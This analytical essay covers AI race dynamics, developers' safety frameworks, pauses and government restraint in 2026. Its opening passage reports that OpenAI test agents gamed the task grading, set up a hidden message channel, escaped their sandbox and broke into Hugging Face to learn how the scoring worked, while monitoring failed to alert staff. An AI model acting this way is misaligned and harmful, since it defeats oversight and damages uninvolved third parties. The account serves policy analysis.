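In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers. The tests used hacking problems so hard that their designers thought some might be impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the agents turned a file-sharing system into a secret message board, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

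The research organizations METR and Redwood Research traced 70,000 messages from 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

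Containment is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of a serious breakout. The chance of at least one breakout is then 41 percent. If four developers cut their own chance to 1 percent, the total falls to 13.5 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth. If the fifth does the same, the total falls to 4.9 percent. The four developers' precautions still help, unlike a sea wall with a gap in it, but they cannot bring the total below 10 percent unless the fifth also reduces its risk.

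Nobody can say with confidence which developer is the weakest link. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

Hirshleifer's landowners suffer from their own neglect, but much of the damage from an AI breakout falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI harms in general. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told Axios that relying only on stronger test environments was a "losing battle" and that the industry needed rules "enforced uniformly and fairly" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

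A better method of containment is a best-shot good, since one developer can invent it and publish it for the others. OpenAI published its lessons from the incident partly for this reason. But each developer has to apply the method. The United States could require American developers to do so, which would cover most of the strongest closed models but not the Chinese ones.

### A slower pace

The effect of a slowdown depends mostly on how many capable developers don't join it, as with the whalers in Schelling's example. Suppose every leading American developer stopped improving its models. If the open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, they would close the measured four-month gap in about four months and then take the lead. This forecast is a judgment, and they might take longer if they depend on learning from American models or if the leaders' unreleased models are much stronger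 than the public ones.

A developer that slows down may also free computing power for its rivals, which would be a form of leakage. If it gives up a contract with a cloud company, that company can rent the same machines to someone else. The large cloud companies could prevent this by refusing to rent the machines out again, but Google and Meta are also developers and would have their own reasons to go faster.

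The United States and China together could bind the developers of nearly all the leading models. They would be a minimal coalition only if both governments gained from a joint slowdown and neither could gain without the other. That depends on how dangerous they think faster development is and how much they value being ahead.

### Race models with few players

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of developers and the gaps between them affect a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins the race. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and if its safety level is 0.7, the chance that it does is 30 percent.

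*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance of winning the market, but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The table gives the probability of disaster in both models. The 2013 figures are for the case where skill and risk-taking matter about equally and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

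| Number of developers | 2013 model, nobody knows anyone's capability | 2013 model, everyone knows | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 81% |

The similar numbers are a coincidence. Gan used another group's illustrative scenario to set the risk for three companies at 75 percent, and chose the contest's settings to fit. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but it too depends on assumptions. In the 2013 model, extra teams make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. In Gan's model, companies may race less hard as their number grows if each new company adds its own danger, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

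Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that more companies make the race riskier, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, a company may race even when it expects to be worse off winning than if nobody raced, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it anyway.

Inequality can reduce the danger by making the leader more secure. In the 2013 model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety that rises with its lead over the second team. With the settings in the table, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at a lead of 0.2 and 20 percent at a lead of 0.8. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company gains more when it stops cooperating if its rivals are near. They listed other conditions that help, including trust,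 a large benefit from cooperating, and little to lose from being the only one to cooperate.

But a company or state that is behind may take more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between a moratorium and a race. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0.6, and a disaster is worth 0. With one value of the model's remaining setting, racing while the frontrunner pauses would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

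The frontrunner then expects 0.96 if both pause and 0.84 if it races alone, so it prefers the moratorium. The laggard expects 0.64 if both pause and 0.68 if it races alone, so it races. If losing the race were worth 0.9, the laggard would prefer the moratorium too. Sharing the benefits of AI with the laggard might therefore help secure a moratorium more than persuading the frontrunner would.

An experiment supports the concern about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player ahead at the end won a prize but faced a risk of losing out that depended on their unsafe choices. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. But the setback affected only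 the player who took the risks, so the experiment doesn't test a shared disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had AI models play it. The models' choices were more extreme than people's.

Whether inequality helps depends on who can cause the harm. A large lead helps in the 2013 model because the losers are harmless. A lead is less reassuring for containment, because a developer in fourth place may have agents that can break into other companies' computers.

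Two developers may also restrain themselves without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, it is an equilibrium for both to race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium. If the danger is high, both firms pace themselves. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. This obstacle exists in practice, since the OpenAI agents in the July break-in included an internal prototype.

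The models differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower pace, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's three-company example, when one company slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. But Gan also found that rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With three companies, this happens if the prize for winning is worth less than three times what each company has at stake anyway, and with five, if it is worth less than 15 times that stake.

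Many of these models have only two players, and some also assume the players are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two identical players to represent the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Models with identical players cannot be used to determine which developer's restraint would matter most.

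### Shared standards

A common standard for testing AI models may become more attractive as more developers adopt it. Auditors can reuse their methods, customers can compare results, and a company that refuses may look careless. If these benefits are large enough, a few early adopters could be a tipping set, a group whose adoption leads the rest to follow. But a developer that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and this loss can outweigh the benefits.

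The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is a partial test. According to Gan, the signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Tipping would require others to join because these six had, so six companies signing together on one day is not evidence of it.

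Earlier self-regulation suggests that outside enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare an American nuclear industry body with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful penalties. Owners of computing power could play a similar role in AI by requiring their customers to meet a standard. That would cover developers who rent computing power, but the accord does not include this. Critics of government intervention cited by Fudenberg and Koh worry that such intervention could mainly protect established companies, much as the CFC treaty helped large producers.

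### Are there really only a few actors?

Counting only the few leading developers may soon be misleading, because others can catch up cheaply. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the open model Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. A few actors may therefore keep control of the most advanced models while last year's abilities spread to thousands of users.

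This matters little for finding software flaws, because newcomers can add discoveries but can't undo anyone else's. It matters more for fixing the flaws, because attackers can use the same cheap models, which leaves maintainers less time to respond.

The objection is strong for containment. Once anyone can download a model that can break into other computers, its developer can no longer ensure that every user contains it. A few developers can control only what happens before release and on their own machines. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

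Slowing progress at the frontier still depends on a few actors, as long as training the strongest models takes enormous computing power. The four-month lag limits how long any group of them could delay it without the rest. Gan found that openness could even slow the race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider the full danger its research added. Releasing a finished model after months of secret work doesn't have this effect.

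New entrants weaken a shared standard if customers can switch to them and no government requires compliance. The Next Web reports that the voluntary US framework for reviewing AI models for cyber risk does not appear to cover open models so far. A standard could work well among large companies that sell to banks and governments while having little influence on who downloads an open model.

Companies are not single actors either. Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology companies care about how people use their products. Staff and investors affect the pace of development mainly if they change the company's decision, but a single team can affect containment without any such decision. OpenAI's researchers had early signs of trouble that the company admitted could have prompted a faster response, and its monitoring systems failed to alert the people running the test.

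## What AI developers and governments did when restraint depended on others

In 2026, the leading AI developers changed their written promises about when they would hold back, paused some of their own work, and sometimes stopped because the US government told them to. The effect of this restraint depended partly on competitors who had not decided to hold back.

### Promises that depend on competitors

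Several AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on competitors taking the same precautions. In October 2024, however, Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

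Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on many developers. Anthropic still recommends strict protections for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and makes three narrower commitments instead.

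| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
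| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, even though the 2013 race model predicts that competitors take the least care when a race is close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

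The second commitment would create a stag hunt if every developer adopted it. All of them might delay, or none might because each is waiting for proof about the others. The condition also becomes harder to meet as more developers catch up. If four competitors each have an independent 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is 66 percent. With eight competitors, it falls to 43 percent. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

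Another part of the policy could make cooperation easier as it spreads. Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models protect them from theft by the strongest plausible attackers, but developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats. Each developer that joined would therefore reduce the others' security costs, the kind of reinforcement a tipping set needs. The saving may be small if the most dangerous thieves are foreign governments.

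Anthropic's rivals had also adopted conditional clauses before 2026. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some protections would be effective for society only if all relevant organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

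### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic argues that a developer who paused alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

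This argument combines two claims. The first, that a lone pause achieves little, is plausible when several competitors are only months behind. The second, that a lone pause does harm, is true only if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. Any company that considers itself the most careful can use the second claim to justify carrying on. If five companies all do so, none pauses, even if all five would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to drop the promise, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

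The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, because if Anthropic could not make such a promise, no one else would. In November 2026, signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision.

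In a threshold model, Anthropic's original promise gave it a threshold of zero, because the promise applied even if nobody else paused. Its threshold is now all the relevant competitors, unless it has a clear lead. Granovetter's crowd of 100 shows how much one changed threshold can matter. But his model assumes that thresholds stay fixed during the process, and Anthropic changed its own because of what it expected competitors to do. Nobody can tell whether it would have kept the old promise if that had required a large sacrifice.

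### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its competitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Under the new rules, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot rule out a real danger within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or test.

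The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains them without live internet access.

Anthropic did not follow in August, saying its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping". There is no public sign that a competitor matched the September pause either.

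The two pauses look more like self-protection than an attempt to slow the whole industry. OpenAI restarted work as it secured its own systems, whatever its competitors were doing. But better containment also protects outsiders such as Hugging Face, so a pause made for self-protection can also provide a collective good. The table uses invented numbers to show how much protection a developer would provide if it considered only its own interests.

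| Length of pause | Added benefit to the developer | Added benefit to everyone, including the developer | Added cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Next two weeks | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Next two weeks | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The developer pauses for two weeks and then resumes, although the group as a whole would gain from a six-week pause. Olson expected this shortfall in a privileged group. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's pauses were too short, because nobody has published estimates of their costs or benefits.

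In a mass tipping model, a pause by one of five leading developers counts as 20 percent participation, and more pauses follow if enough of the others have thresholds that low. But Anthropic's stated reason for continuing was that it didn't have OpenAI's problem. If that was its real reason, pauses by three more competitors would not have led it to pause.

### A petition and a six-week delay

Mass tipping models fit the companies' employees better. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. As The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development.

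Two days later, more than 1,200 people had signed. Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that momentum for a pause or a way of pacing AI had reached "a historic tipping point". If the companies really were in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, no amount of momentum would lead them to slow down. Signatures can reach a tipping point because each new name makes it safer for the next person to sign. But the signers had asked for tools to slow AI down and had not agreed to slow down themselves. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes its view that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

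The break-in explains OpenAI's first pause better than the letter does, because OpenAI changed the systems that had failed. OpenAI announced the pause three weeks after the letter, so an observer who expected the petition to tip the companies might have counted the pause as a success.

Anthropic made a more deliberate attempt to influence its competitors on 30 November. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company postponed its newest model and limited employees' use of it because safeguards against misuse and unauthorized actions were not good enough. It might extend the delay in January. It also planned to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train the next one.

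Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that examples like this will start a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competitors then have a reason to adopt it, because they lose recruits if they refuse.

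If he is right, Anthropic might be a tipping set for practices that recruits care about and that cost little to copy. But his evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't count how often competitors followed. He also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. A costly delay is a harder test than a new safety practice, and a week after the announcement it was too early to tell whether anyone would follow.

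Besides relying on Anthropic's example, Amodei wants laws that would slow AI development, though he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals include outside evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such laws would bind companies that ignored Anthropic's example, much as the CFC treaty bound DuPont's competitors.

### What the US government could compel

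The government had already shown that it could stop a company directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare reported in October that the administration had in practice created a licensing system, although an executive order that June had said it did not create a licensing requirement.

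The government could block Anthropic's releases without any other company's agreement, so the distribution of thresholds in the industry was irrelevant. But an order against one developer has the same weakness as a pause by one, because competitors can keep working and may win its customers. The order could therefore do little to slow the industry, though it could protect the public from a danger that only Anthropic's models posed.

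Officials may have intervened in other cases. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without fully explaining its role. Some delays that look voluntary may therefore have been responses to official pressure.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought six companies together on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form the promised safety teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

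By signing together, the six avoided the risk of going first, as the parties to an all-or-none contract do. But those parties get a refund if one of them fails to pay, and the accord has no equivalent protection. Participation went from none to six in a day because the government had convened them, whereas a mass tipping model would have predicted that a few early signers would bring in the rest over time. The public record doesn't show whether any of the six would have signed alone, or what they expected to happen if they refused.

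| Measure | What holds a company to it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework | Its board must approve changes, and it must publish them |
| OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay | The company's own decision |
| White House Accord | Reputation and government pressure, but no penalties |
| June export-control order | Law |

Some promises have partly become law. GovAI points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic handles its duties under these laws in separate documents, so its conditional promises to delay remain voluntary.

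### Can a few companies keep a mathematical secret?

The hardest case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, had urged a faster move to such standards three days before the statement.

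The New York Times had just reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research. Their statement does not mention a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and increased safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The next day, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) includes the account of Reuters' two anonymous sources. They said Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

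The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

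Whether two or three companies are enough depends on what they are trying to prevent. They can keep their own findings secret, at least until someone else makes the same discovery. They may also be able to prevent theft by pausing, because that would leave less new research to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A pause by American companies could therefore slow China down even if Chinese researchers carried on.

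They cannot prevent an independent discovery, so any capable outsider can undo that effort. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could as well. Suppose three outside groups each have a 2 percent chance per month of finding a particular weakness. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is 30 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance per month, it is 85 percent. The disagreement depends heavily on this monthly rate, which is unknown.

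Six months matters because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations may take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to this research, Chinese developers might make the same discoveries before the move was complete. But the companies used unreleased models, so other developers may be further behind than comparisons of public models suggest. The companies also won't disclose exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of any lead remains.

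A pause also harms defenders. Finding a weakness is a best-shot good if the discoverer warns the people who can replace the vulnerable system. If the best American teams stop looking, the next discovery is more likely to come from someone who keeps it for an attack. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong against a long pause in research, while the risk of theft is a better reason for a short pause and for tight control of what the companies already know.

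When the three American companies pause, a foreign rival's chance of being first improves, which may give it more reason to continue. A mass tipping model would therefore be misleading here, because it implies that the three pauses are progress towards a general halt. The companies also seem to have responded to the NSA's request rather than to each other. The reports do not show exactly what work stopped, or whether the NSA threatened the companies with consequences for refusing.

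### Talks between the United States and China

China's government could restrict many of the AI developers that American restraint does not cover. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but said the United States should still pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

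A hotline can help if each government is willing to restrain its developers as long as the other does the same, because prompt reports reduce doubt about what the other is doing. It does not limit what either may build. Export controls also mean that China would have to cooperate while it is behind, and the model of a frontrunner and a laggard suggests why it might refuse unless it expects to share in the benefits.

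Cryptography is a poor subject for a first agreement. Each government gains from reading the other's messages, so each would have a reason to continue the research in secret. Containing AI agents is more promising, because an agent that escapes in either country could damage computers in both.
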